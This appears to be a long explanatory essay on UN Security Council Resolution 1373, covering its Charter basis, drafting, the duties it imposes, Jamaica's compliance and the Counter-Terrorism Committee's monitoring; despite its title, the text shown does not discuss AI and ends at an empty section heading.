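# Security Council Resolution 1373, the global counterterrorism regime, and the prospect of a similar mandate against rogue AI

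## What is Resolution 1373, and why does it bind every state?

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373 requires all states to act against terrorists and the people who fund them. The Council adopted it on 28 September 2001, 17 days after Al-Qaida's attacks on New York and Washington. States must make financing terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of those involved and deny them safe haven. The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) monitors their compliance. The resolution names no country and has no end date. No parliament voted on it and no government outside the Council signed it, yet it bound all 189 states that were then UN members (there are now 193). It binds them because of several articles of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that every member accepts on joining.

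### Who votes, and who can block

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot serve two terms in a row. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, each Council member has one vote, and a decision needs nine votes in favour. On non-procedural matters, those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto.

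Read literally, the UN Charter's voting rule requires all five permanent members to vote in favour of a resolution. In practice, a permanent member can block a resolution only by voting against it, not by abstaining. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted this reading in a 1971 opinion on Namibia. The handbook site The Procedure of the UN Security Council gives an extreme example from 2020, when Resolution 2504 passed with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining.

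The great powers made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, they argued that nobody could expect them to take on the duty of keeping the peace under decisions they had opposed. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, describes how the US senator Tom Connally responded when smaller states objected. He told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. By the end of 2025, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes.

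Article 27 limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a paragraph of Article 52 on settlement through regional bodies. The rule does not apply to Chapter VII, under which the Council can order binding measures, so a permanent member may veto a Chapter VII measure aimed at itself.

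Even within Chapter VI the rule has fallen out of use. The last member to abstain on this ground was Argentina in June 1960 (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2014). In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft that would have declared the referendum in Crimea invalid. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) classifies that draft as a Chapter VI text and found that no Council member at the meeting said Russia had to abstain.

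Resolution 1373 binds the five permanent members as it does every other state, but the Council could adopt it only because none of the five vetoed it. The resolution has no end date, and repealing it would require another vote under the same rule, so any one of the five can keep it in force by vetoing the repeal.

### From a finding to a duty

Under Article 39, the first article of Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council must determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists before it can recommend or order a response. The Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) makes this finding in its preamble, which says that the September 11 attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", constitute a threat to international peace and security. This finding covers all international terrorism, whereas one confined to Al-Qaida would have been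 a weak basis for ordering every state to act against every terrorist.

Once it has made a finding, the Council may choose measures short of armed force under Article 41, or force under Article 42. Article 41 measures "may include" cutting off trade, transport, post and diplomatic relations, so the list is open. But requiring states to write new crimes into national law is not much like anything on it, and lawyers dispute whether Article 41 allows this. In 1373 the Council cited Chapter VII as a whole and no particular article. The law professor Hinojosa-Martínez, in *A Critical Assessment of the Implementation of Security Council Resolution 1373*, thinks it clear that the Council relied on Article 41, and points out that Colombia, then a Council member, named that article as the basis in a debate four weeks later.

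What turns a Council choice into a duty is Article 25, in which the members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Consent is still there, but states gave it once, in advance, when they joined. Article 48 adds that the Council may call on all members to act or only on some, and in 1373 it chose all. (Strictly, the Council addressed "all States" while the Charter binds members. Switzerland was the largest state outside in 2001, and it joined the next year.)

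A state's duties under Resolution 1373 override its conflicting treaty obligations, because Article 103 of the United Nations Charter provides that obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement. If a state has agreed in an investment treaty to let foreign investors take their money out freely, and it learns that one of them is paying for a bomb plot, it must still freeze the money. Article 103 does not change domestic law, however, so governments still had to get the necessary statutes through their own legislatures.

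Article 25 applies to the Council's "decisions", so whether a paragraph of a resolution binds states depends largely on its verb. Paragraphs 1 and 2 of 1373 open with "Decides" and contain the orders on financing, safe haven, prosecution and border control. In paragraph 3, which opens with "Calls upon", the Council asks states to exchange information, join the existing terrorism treaties and check that asylum seekers have not taken part in terrorism. A state therefore breaches the Charter if it leaves terrorist financing legal, but not if it stays out of one of those treaties.

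The verb is strong evidence of whether a paragraph is binding, but it is not conclusive. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice considered a resolution's wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter articles behind it, and treated as binding a paragraph that began with "calls upon". Paragraph 6 of 1373 uses both verbs: the Council "decides" to set up the monitoring committee and then "calls upon" states to report to it within 90 days. Hinojosa-Martínez still counts reporting as an obligation. He also observes that the committee has since encouraged states to carry out all three paragraphs in a similarly cooperative way, which has made the distinction between them less clear.

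### Counterterrorism law before September 2001

By 2001, governments had written twelve terrorism treaties, the first in 1963. They had never agreed on a general definition of terrorism, so the treaties dealt with specific acts, such as hijacking aircraft, taking hostages, attacking diplomats, seizing ships and bombing public places. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and many states had not joined. Lederer (2001), in *UN OKs Resolution Against Terrorism*, reported for the Associated Press that only five of the twelve had more than 100 parties. According to Rosand (2003), in *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism*, only Botswana and the United Kingdom had joined all twelve before the September 11 attacks.

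The most relevant of these treaties is the newest, the Terrorist Financing Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1999 after France opened negotiations in 1998. Its parties must make it a crime to provide or collect money knowing or intending that it will be used for a terrorist attack. The convention defines such an attack as an offence under any of nine older treaties, or any other violence meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government.

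The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. Its ratification list shows that on the day of the 11 September attacks, 20 months after it opened for signature, it had four parties: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. Of the fifteen states that voted for Resolution 1373, only the United Kingdom had ratified the convention. The other fourteen voted to require every state to criminalise terrorist financing before they had accepted that duty by treaty themselves. The United States ratified in June 2002 and China in April 2006.

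Ratifications then came quickly. The convention entered into force on 10 April 2002, and UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force* reports that 22 of its first 26 parties had joined after the attacks. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* page now lists 191 parties. The Council's appeal in paragraph 3 came within three weeks of the attacks, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the rush to join.

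Before 2001, the Security Council responded to terrorism with sanctions against particular governments. It imposed them on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, on Sudan in 1996 over suspects in an attempt to kill Egypt's president, and on Taliban-run Afghanistan in 1999 for sheltering Osama bin Laden. Each set of sanctions came with demands that the government could meet to get relief. Libya got relief after it handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial. The Council lifted the Sudan sanctions on 28 September 2001, the same day it adopted Resolution 1373, after Sudanese officials had made what The Washington Institute calls conciliatory statements. The Afghan sanctions grew into the 1267 list, the Council's list of people and groups whose assets every state must freeze.

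Those sanctions also bound every state, but Resolution 1373 was new in having no particular target. Marschik (2005) reviews the Council's growing powers in the 1990s, when it set up war crimes tribunals and administered territories, and argues that until 2001 all such activity was linked to a specific conflict in a specific place. Rosand quotes the lawyer Paul Szasz, who says the Council had for the first time used Chapter VII to order all states to take certain actions without aiming to discipline one country. Lawyers call such a text a legislative resolution, meaning one that sets general duties for all states, with no end date and no tie to a single conflict or country. Resolution 1373 also had no exit condition, because no single government could satisfy one.

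### Seventeen days

The Council first responded on 12 September with Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks, called them a threat to international peace and security and recognised the right of self-defence. A new American ambassador, John Negroponte, presented his credentials a week later, and on 20 September he met the Council's president for that month, Jean-David Levitte of France, to discuss what else the Council might do (Aita 2001, *U.S. Begins Consultations at UN*, State Department news service).

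The United States wrote the draft and proposed it on Wednesday 26 September, according to PBS NewsHour's *United Nations Calls on World to Crack Down on Terrorism* (2001). Lederer reported that the Council adopted it just over 24 hours after its formal introduction. Washington reportedly wanted the resolution in place before the General Assembly opened a debate on terrorism the following Monday, according to VOA.

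The drafters could work at that speed partly because they borrowed from existing texts. Negroponte said the resolution drew heavily on ones the UN had already approved (Aita 2001, *UN Security Council Enacts New Measures Against Terrorism*). Hinojosa-Martínez traces several of the orders in paragraph 2 to an earlier General Assembly declaration, and the duty to criminalise financing to the 1999 convention. The drafters also left out the hardest question, the definition of terrorism. According to Rosand, the main reason was that the sponsors wanted the resolution to pass quickly, and a definition would have brought into the Council the dispute that had already stalled work on a comprehensive terrorism treaty in the Assembly's legal committee.

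Some governments, particularly in the Middle East, complained in private that the Council was usurping the General Assembly's role. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, replied that the Assembly route and ratification would take months and that the threat was immediate. The record of the financing convention supports his point about speed and suggests that even "months" was optimistic. But his reply did less to answer the complaint itself, which was about who had a say. The 174 UN members outside the Council had no vote on a text that would require many of them to rewrite their criminal law.

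The meeting was a formality that lasted no more than about five minutes. Members had prepared the draft in earlier consultations, nobody objected when Levitte proposed an immediate vote, and all fifteen voted in favour. The accounts agree on the vote and the short meeting but differ on the hour. The UN Security Council's record of its *4385th meeting* (2001) puts it between 9:55 and 10 p.m. The United Nations press release *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) puts it between 10:50 and 10:53 p.m., and UN News also reported a vote shortly before eleven. The earlier time is probably more reliable, because the press release carries a notice that it is not an official record, but I would not put much weight on the hour.

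Council members often explain their votes, and those explanations help lawyers work out later what a resolution obliges states to do. No member explained its vote on the night the Council adopted Resolution 1373, when only the president spoke, and the consultations that produced the draft took place in private.

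## What does Resolution 1373 require states to do?

Council members gave no explanations of vote, so governments had to work out their new duties from the text, which is short. Paragraphs 1 and 2 contain eleven orders, and paragraph 3 contains seven appeals. The orders on money, in paragraph 1, changed existing law the most.

### Money

Paragraph 1 of the resolution requires states to prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts. They must make it a crime for their nationals, or anyone on their territory, to wilfully provide or collect funds intending or knowing that the money will pay for terrorist acts. They must freeze "without delay" the assets of anyone who commits, attempts or helps with terrorist acts, of the companies such people control, and of the people who act for them. They must also forbid anyone under their authority to make funds or "financial or other related services"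 available for the benefit of such people.

The Security Council took its description of the crime of terrorist financing almost word for word from the 1999 Terrorist Financing Convention. Article 2 of that United Nations treaty applies to anyone who "by any means, directly or indirectly, unlawfully and wilfully" provides or collects funds for terrorism. The Council kept most of the phrase but dropped "unlawfully".

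The freeze goes well beyond the convention, as Hinojosa-Martínez shows by comparing the two texts. The convention covers money that someone has used or set aside for a terrorist offence, and the proceeds of such offences. Resolution 1373 requires states to freeze all of that person's assets. If a shopkeeper sends $500 to a bomb plot, the convention covers the $500, while the resolution also covers his shop, his bank account and everything else he owns, even if none of it had to do with the plot. The Council set no standard of proof for the freeze and made no provision for notice, appeal or living expenses.

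Hinojosa-Martínez found that the convention has no equivalent to the ban on services. The convention mainly required banks that play no part in terrorist financing to check their customers and report suspicious transactions. The Council included the word "wilful" in its order to criminalize terrorist financing but left it out of the order on services, so each state has to decide whether a bank that unknowingly serves a terrorist has broken the law.

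### Support, borders and trials

Paragraph 2 requires governments to give terrorists no support, "active or passive", to suppress recruitment, and to cut off the supply of weapons. They must warn other states of coming attacks, deny safe haven to terrorists and their backers, and stop them from using the country as a base against others. They must bring to justice anyone who takes part in terrorist acts, including by planning or paying for them, and make such acts serious crimes with punishments that reflect their seriousness. They must also help other states with criminal cases and maintain controls on borders and travel documents.

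The resolution requires states to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance" with investigations, language also borrowed nearly verbatim from Article 12 of the Terrorist Financing Convention.

A state can finish passing a criminal statute, but controlling its borders is a continuing task. Hinojosa-Martínez argues that the complex or costly duties can only be duties to cooperate and improve, because it would be unrealistic to demand the same result from every state. This reading is sensible, and the Council's monitors have worked largely this way in practice. However, the resolution's wording gives it little support, because the Council used the same verb to require "effective border controls" as it did to require criminal laws.

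The resolution requires states to bring terrorists to justice but doesn't specify how. According to Hinojosa-Martínez, the CTC read this as a duty either to extradite suspects or to prosecute them at home. In 2004 the Council called upon states to apply that principle.

In paragraph 3 the Council asks states to take certain steps, including joining the terrorism treaties, but does not require them to. Szasz (2002), in *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, notes that the Council showed a similar reluctance to order ratification after the 1991 Gulf War, when it imposed very severe terms on Iraq but only "invited" it to ratify the treaty banning biological weapons. An order to ratify in September 2001 would also have embarrassed the United States, which wrote the resolution but had not yet sent the Terrorist Financing Convention to its Senate.

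Paragraph 3 also calls on states not to accept a political motive as a reason for refusing extradition. In a report that the UN Security Council circulated as *Letter dated 29 August 2003*, Samoa said that its Supreme Court could still refuse to extradite a suspect for an offence "of a political character", and defended this as consistent with its human rights duties. This did not breach the resolution, because paragraph 3 only calls on states to act and does not require them to. But Samoa had joined the Terrorist Financing Convention, and Article 14 forbids parties to treat terrorist financing as a political offence, so refusing extradition for that crime is much harder to defend.

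### What the drafters left out of the treaty

In Resolution 1373, the Security Council imposed many of the duties in the Terrorist Financing Convention but kept few of the limits that states had agreed to along with them. Article 3 of the Convention exempts most cases that take place within one country and involve only its own nationals. Article 15 lets a state refuse extradition or legal help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion. Article 17 guarantees fair treatment to anyone facing proceedings, and Article 21 preserves the law of armed conflict. When a state seizes funds, the Convention also protects third parties who acted in good faith.

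Resolution 1373 contains none of these clauses. It mentions human rights once, in its appeal about asylum seekers. The convention's protections still applied to states that had joined it, and human rights treaties still bound their parties. But a state that had joined neither took on the new duties with very little written guidance on their limits.

A party can also leave the convention on one year's notice under Article 27, whereas no state can withdraw from a Council decision while it remains a UN member. No member publicly explained why the resolution has no end date. An end date probably seemed pointless, since no foreseeable event would end the threat from terrorism in general, and it would be odd to order states to write new crimes into their law for a year or two.

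### Terrorism without a definition

The Council orders states to act against terrorists but doesn't define the term. It could have used the convention's definition, which is fairly narrow. Beyond the offences in older treaties, that definition covers only attacks on civilians and others "not taking an active part in the hostilities". An insurgent ambush of soldiers in a civil war would therefore generally fall outside it.

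The Council avoided defining terrorism partly because the resolution's sponsors wanted speed. Ben Saul, a professor of international law, argues in the Global Observatory's *The Legal Black Hole in United Nations Counterterrorism* (2021) that the fifteen members would probably have failed to agree on a definition, and that other states might have rejected one if they had. Individual states were also generally content to decide for themselves what counted as terrorism. Saul quotes Greenstock, the British ambassador, as saying, "What looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism."

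This causes a practical problem, because many extradition laws let a state hand over a suspect only if the act is a crime in both countries. Suppose one state treats raising money for a rebel movement as terrorist financing, and its neighbour considers the movement lawful. A fundraiser who crosses into the neighbouring state may escape both extradition and trial, even though each state can say it has carried out Resolution 1373. Some governments have also adopted definitions vague enough to use against their critics.

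The Council came closest to filling the gap after the siege of a school in Beslan, Russia, in September 2004, in which more than 300 people died, most of them children. Russia proposed a new text within weeks, and all fifteen members voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1566* (2004) on 8 October. Paragraph 3 describes acts that meet all of these conditions:

- The person intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages.
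- The purpose is to create terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it.
- The act is already an offence under one of the international terrorism treaties.

The Council "recalls" that nothing can justify such acts and "calls upon" states to prevent and punish them. It acted under Chapter VII but did not order any state to adopt the description.

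Members disagreed about the meaning of the paragraph they had just approved. In the UN Security Council's *5053rd meeting* (2004), Brazil called it compromise language with a clear political message, not an attempt to define terrorism. The United States said other acts were terrorist too, including some treaty offences that require no particular intent.

Saul notes that the description has won praise on human rights grounds for being so narrow, but he thinks it is too narrow to serve as a general definition. A gunman who kills thirty shoppers to frighten a city meets the first two conditions but often not the third, because the treaties do not generally cover attacks with small arms. Attacks on power grids or financial systems that are not meant to hurt anyone do not meet the first condition. In the Global Observatory article, Saul found that the paragraph had not noticeably influenced national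 laws, and he saw little sign that the Council or its expert staff had pressed states to follow it.

A comprehensive convention on terrorism would give the states that joined it a binding definition. The General Assembly has been negotiating one since 2000 without finishing it. Governments agree more on the core of the definition than on who should be exempt from it. Many members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC), an association of mostly Muslim states, have wanted to exempt struggles against foreign occupation, but other governments refuse. States also dispute how far the treaty should cover the conduct of regular armed forces.

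The same disagreement arose at the meeting on Resolution 1566. Turkey, speaking for the OIC, said an earlier draft had caused serious misgivings over resistance to foreign occupation. Algeria welcomed the final text because it did not confuse such resistance with terrorism. The American ambassador, John Danforth, said the same text rejected the idea that national liberation could ever justify the deliberate massacre of innocents. These positions can be reconciled in principle, since a state may support resistance and still condemn attacks on civilians, but judges applying a treaty would need to know which acts of resistance were crimes.

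In Resolution 1566 the Council urged states to finish the comprehensive convention by consensus, which lets any determined group of governments delay it. The Council made the same appeal about a treaty on nuclear terrorism, which the General Assembly adopted in 2005. Negotiators of that treaty had to agree on a specific set of acts involving radioactive material and nuclear facilities, but did not have to define terrorism in general.

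### How Jamaica complied

To comply, most states had to change domestic law, ratify treaties and set up systems against terrorist financing, according to a United Nations account of a Security Council debate in 2002. Jamaica, for example, had "no legislation specific to terrorism or terrorist acts", according to its first report, which the Council circulated as *Letter dated 27 December 2001*. Its forfeiture laws covered crimes such as drug offences and money laundering. A court could freeze a suspected terrorist's assets only in a civil lawsuit for damages, and only if the suspect seemed likely to move them out of the plaintiff's reach.

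Jamaica's government set up a committee of several ministries, with a group of lawyers to draft a bill. A year later it answered the CTC's questions paragraph by paragraph, in a report that the UN Security Council circulated as *Letter dated 12 December 2002*. The table compares the gaps in those two reports with the law Jamaica eventually passed, *The Terrorism Prevention Act* (2005).

| Duty in Resolution 1373 | Jamaica before the Act | Under the Act |
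|---|---|---|
| Criminalise financing | No law against collecting money for terrorism | Up to life imprisonment for individuals, a fine for companies |
| Freeze assets and forbid services | Freezing only through a civil lawsuit | A judge lists a person or group, and anyone who knowingly deals with its property or provides related financial services commits a crime |
| Suppress recruitment | No law against recruiting for terrorism | Recruiting counts as participating in a terrorist group |
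| Bring terrorists to justice | Courts generally limited to acts in Jamaica | The definition of terrorist activity includes acts abroad |

Some of the resolution's duties needed less work. Jamaica could already help foreign prosecutors, even if the act was not a crime in Jamaica. Jamaican prosecutors allowed 35 days to obtain documents and 56 days to obtain testimony.

Jamaica's government introduced the bill in October 2003, according to its *Report of the Government of Jamaica to the Counter-Terrorism Committee* (2004). The Act dates from June 2005, more than three and a half years after Resolution 1373. It contains Jamaica's own definition of terrorism, which covers acts that intentionally kill, seriously injure or endanger people, and serious property damage likely to cause such harm. The conduct must have a political, religious or ideological purpose and aim to intimidate the public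 or compel someone to act. Unlike Resolution 1566, the definition does not require all such conduct to be an offence under an existing treaty. That fits Saul's finding, although the bill was already before parliament when the Council adopted Resolution 1566.

Jamaica also added limits that the Council had left out. It exempted acts in armed conflict that comply with international law, the official activities of armed forces under other rules of international law, and protests and strikes that are not meant to endanger people. Its financing crime applies only to those who act "without lawful justification or excuse", a phrase with roughly the same effect as the "unlawfully" that the Council dropped.

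Freezing assets required a legal procedure as well as a criminal offence. The Director of Public Prosecutions must apply to a Supreme Court judge, who decides without hearing the other side. The director has seven days to publish the order in a daily newspaper, and the affected person or group has 60 days from publication to ask for a review. In the review, the judge may hear sensitive evidence in the absence of that person or group but must provide a summary of the reasons. The director must reconsider each listing every six months.

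An application can rest on a UN listing or on the director's own reasonable grounds. The second route allows a national designation, in which a state imposes a freeze under Resolution 1373 without a UN listing. Jamaica was slow to use this route. Our Today, a Jamaican news site, reported at one point that all the country's orders so far concerned people and groups on UN lists. On 19 June 2026, the Supreme Court of Jamaica's *Formal Order* (2026) listed Trevor Forrest, also known as Shaikh Abdullah Faisal, under the second route. The director had applied the day before, citing a conviction in New York and ties to Islamic State.

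Other states moved much faster. Canada's cabinet approved the *United Nations Suppression of Terrorism Regulations* (2001) on 2 October 2001, four days after the Council's vote, because an older statute let it carry out Article 41 measures by regulation. Norway issued a provisional ordinance within a week, and stated in its *Second report to the Counter-Terrorism Committee* (2002) that its law had met the resolution's requirements since the day of the ordinance.

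States needed people to enforce their terrorism laws, which was a heavy demand on small states. Samoa, with fewer than 200,000 people, passed its terrorism law in April 2002. By August 2003 it also had a financial intelligence unit to receive reports of suspicious transactions, and a crime unit staffed from the police, immigration and customs services. The heads of the main agencies met private companies every month to discuss border security.

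Samoa was also trying to meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF issued eight special recommendations on terrorist financing a month after the Council's vote, and the IMF found that they overlapped considerably with the resolution and the 1999 convention. A government could satisfy much of all three with one bill, so it is hard to know which of them prompted a particular law. Jamaica kept adding to its terrorism law, and *The Terrorism Prevention (Amendment) Act, 2011* required businesses to report suspicious transactions even if the customer never completed them.

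### Duties added since 2005

The Council has since extended these duties, most importantly in four resolutions that it adopted unanimously.

| Resolution | Binding orders | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 1624 (2005) | None | Ban incitement to terrorism by law, prevent it, and deny safe haven to people credibly suspected of it |
| 2178 (2014) | Criminalise travelling abroad for terrorism or terrorist training, and funding or organising such travel; refuse entry and transit to suspected foreign fighters | Require airlines to provide passenger data in advance |
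| 2396 (2017) | Require airlines to provide passenger data in advance; develop the capacity to analyse booking records; create watch lists and systems for collecting biometric data | Share watch lists and biometric data with other states |
| 2462 (2019) | Criminalise funding a terrorist or terrorist group for any purpose, even without a link to a particular attack | Take account of possible effects on purely humanitarian work |

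Resolution 1624 has the least legal force because the Council did not invoke Chapter VII and used the words "calls upon" when asking states to prohibit incitement. The Council had already declared in Resolution 1373 that inciting terrorism was contrary to the purposes of the UN, but it had not told states to criminalize it. It did ask states to report on what they had done, and it circulated Jamaica's report as *Letter dated 1 July 2008*.

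Resolution 2178 responded to the thousands of people travelling to join Islamic State and other groups in Syria and Iraq. States must be able to prosecute people for travelling, or trying to travel, to take part in terrorist acts or to give or receive terrorist training. A person can therefore commit the crime at an airport, long before any attack. Whether the journey is criminal depends on what counts as terrorism, which the Council still left each state to define. The duty to refuse entry does not apply to a state's own nationals or permanent residents.

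In 2014 the Council called on states to have airlines send them passport and flight details in advance, and in 2017 it made this mandatory in Resolution 2396. The same resolution orders states to develop the ability to use booking records, which can include contact and payment details. It also requires them to set up biometric systems that help to identify terrorists, but this order is looser because it lists fingerprints, photographs and facial recognition only as examples of what states might collect.

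Resolution 1373 ordered states in 2001 to criminalise the financing of terrorist acts. It also ordered them to prohibit other payments to terrorists, but did not specify that these must be serious crimes. Resolution 2462 closed that gap in 2019. A state must now be able to prosecute someone who knowingly pays a terrorist's rent, even if the money has no connection with an attack. Jamaica's 2005 Act already covered money that the giver knows will benefit a terrorist group.

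In its resolutions of 2014, 2017 and 2019, the Council attached human rights language to the new requirements, which it had not done in 2001. It urged states to consider how their laws against terrorist financing affect aid work, but did not require them to exempt humanitarian groups. Each state's law therefore still determines whether an aid organisation can legally pay an armed group a fee to reach a besieged town.

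## How does the Council check compliance and help states that cannot comply?

Resolution 1373 gave states 90 days to report to the Council on what they had done to carry it out. The Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) had no inspectors in 2001, and the Council set no penalty for an inadequate report. The Council has since added expert staff, country visits and a way of matching weaker states with donors, but it has never added a penalty. The strongest pressure on states to carry out the financial parts of the resolution comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which is outside the UN.

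### From reports to surveys

The 90 days ran out on 27 December 2001. According to *UNSC 1373 and the War against Terror* (Schenker, 2001), the CTC issued a work plan that October in which it asked each government what laws it had passed or was considering, what executive action it had taken, and how it was working with other states. The CTC hired experts on contracts of three months to a year to help it examine the answers. It then sent each government more questions, which the government answered in another report. Jamaica wrote its first two reports as part of this exchange.

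Almost every government reported at first. In *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism*, Rosand lists only three that had not done so by April 2003: São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu. Even Iraq and North Korea had reported, which he attributes to a wish to be seen as complying. But participation fell in later rounds. According to the International Peace Institute's *Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED)*, 191 countries sent a first report and only 26 sent a fourth. The institute, a New York think tank, links the fall to objections to the Council legislating for everyone and to fatigue among governments that had to write several reports under different terrorism resolutions.

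Written reports also let a government describe its law accurately without mentioning that nobody enforced it. In April 2003 the CTC began to discuss whether it needed a way to find out what states were doing in practice. In March 2004 the Council created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), which became operational in December 2005. The Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Our Mandate* puts CTED's staff at about 40, half of them legal experts. In its early years CTED cost about $8 million a year, according to the International Peace Institute, or roughly $41,000 for each UN member it had to monitor.

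In 2006 the CTC moved the main job of writing reports from governments to CTED. Fewer states were replying by then, and the Counter-Terrorism Committee (2013) later explained that the detail in their replies had become a poorer guide to what they were doing. CTED now keeps a Detailed Implementation Survey on each state and prepares an Overview of Implementation Assessment for the CTC to approve. Its desk officers work from the state's replies, government websites, reports from earlier visits and the findings of other bodies, including FATF.

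The Counter-Terrorism Committee (2021) revised the procedures now in use. A subcommittee has five days to object to a new overview, and then the full committee has another five. If nobody objects, the overview passes and the chair sends it to the government along with the survey. The government normally has 12 months to respond, and the committee reviews the state's progress again within 15 months.

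Every six months CTED draws up an internal list of governments that are late or have not answered. The vice-chair responsible can then invite a listed government's ambassador to a meeting, have a reminder sent, or recommend a later deadline. The CTC also posts a table on its website showing when it wrote to each state and when the state replied. The reply date is blank for governments that never answer.

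### A visit to Hungary

CTED can visit a state only if the state is on a list that the CTC approves each year and its government consents, a condition that the Counter-Terrorism Committee (2021) repeated when it adapted visits to the pandemic. In its *Framework Document for CTC Visits to States* (2005), the Committee told visiting experts to judge whether a state met its obligations and, if it did not, whether it lacked the means and whether outside help could fix the problem. If a state could do more with what it already had, the experts were to "make suggestions".

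Hungary is one of the few states whose cycle outsiders can follow, because its government published the Counter-Terrorism Committee's report. CTED prepared a survey in 2019, Hungary responded in 2020, and the first visit took place in June 2025, nearly 24 years after the Council adopted Resolution 1373. The delegation of eleven consisted of seven people from CTED and one each from the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the World Customs Organization and the EU police agency Europol. Over three days they questioned officials from the ministries, police, intelligence services, central bank and prosecutor's office. They also inspected Budapest airport and the Röszke border crossing, met civil society groups, and presented their main findings to the government on the last afternoon.

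One of the CTC's 72 recommendations shows how the process can lead a state to change its procedures. Hungary had been freezing terrorist assets through European Union procedures and had no national mechanism for making designations under Resolution 1373. The report's summary still includes advice to create one, but Hungary had done so by the time the CTC made its recommendations, and the CTC advised it to manage the mechanism actively. The timing suggests that the visit helped, though Hungary may have had other reasons.

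Several of the Counter-Terrorism Committee's recommendations call for limits that the Council left out of Resolution 1373 in 2001. The Committee told Hungary to notify people whose assets it freezes, explain how they can seek removal from the list, and let them draw on the money for basic expenses. The Committee has no definition of terrorism of its own, but it criticised Hungary's as too broad. Hungary's definition covers an intent to "change or interfere with" the social or economic order of another state, and prosecutors might apply it to protest or civil disobedience.

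The report ends by listing areas where Hungary might benefit from help, such as tracing cryptocurrency and assessing which charities face a real risk of abuse by terrorists.

After a visit, CTED and the government follow a timetable. The table compares the 2005 framework with the Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Updated guidelines for enhancing the Committee's post-visit follow-up* (2018).

| Step | 2005 rules | 2018 rules |
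|---|---|---|
| CTED gives the CTC a preliminary assessment | No separate step | 2 weeks after the visit |
| CTED completes a draft report | 30 days after the visit | 45 days after the visit |
| The government comments on the draft | Within 30 days | Within 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
| CTED submits the final draft to the CTC | Within another 15 days | Within another 15 days |
| The government reports what it has done | Within 90 days | Within 6 months of receiving the final report |

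If the government does not comment on the draft, the CTC may adopt the report anyway. If the government's last reply is three months late, a vice-chair should arrange a meeting with its representatives. Within 12 months of the report's adoption, CTED must tell the CTC what the government has done about the recommendations.

By June 2026 CTED had made more than 220 visits to more than 122 states, according to the Counter-Terrorism Committee (2026). In September 2024 the figures were 205 and 119, according to the Committee's *Assessments* page. CTED is therefore making about nine visits a year, most of them to states it has visited before, and about 70 UN members have never had one. Follow-up can be slow. CTED returned to Italy in March 2026 to check on recommendations from 2015, according to the Counter-Terrorism Committee (2026). A month earlier, the EAG (2026), a regional body that fights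 money laundering in Eurasia, joined CTED in Tajikistan for the first follow-up to a comprehensive visit in 2017.

### Why the CTC has never declared a state in breach

The CTC has never declared a state in breach of Resolution 1373, partly because of its mandate. The Council authorised the committee that runs the 1267 list to report on alleged violations of those sanctions but, as Rosand points out, gave the CTC no such explicit power. Greenstock, the CTC's first chairman, described it in October 2001 as a monitoring and analytical body and said its job was neither to enforce the law nor to define terrorism. Without a definition, the CTC would have struggled to rule that a government was sheltering terrorists if the government called them a liberation movement.

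The CTC's membership makes it even harder to find a state in breach. All 15 Council members sit on the committee, which works by consensus, so an accused government would need only one of them to block the finding. A single member can already hold up an ordinary desk survey under the silence procedure.

Dialogue also suited the many states willing to comply but unable to do so quickly. Jamaica took more than three years to pass its Act, and a public rebuke in 2002 would not have fixed its shortage of legal drafters. Some governments would probably have stopped cooperating if the CTC had begun passing judgment on them.

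The CTC got access in return for its restraint. More than 122 governments have let foreign experts question their prosecutors and inspect their borders, and fewer would do so if the experts' notes could lead to sanctions. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, a former CTED official, writes in the Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025) that visits often get different parts of a government to talk to one another, because they have to agree on answers to CTED's questions.

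The CTC gave up any means of pressuring governments that could comply but chose not to. In November 2001, Schenker thought the implicit threat of coercion could push reluctant states to act. He predicted that the resolution's success would depend on the Council's willingness to enforce it with sanctions or even force. The International Peace Institute reports that the CTC has been criticized for its reluctance to name states. Dialogue works reasonably well with a government like Samoa's, which wanted to comply but lacked staff. It works much less well with one that tolerates an armed group because the group is useful to it.

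### Reports that few people can read

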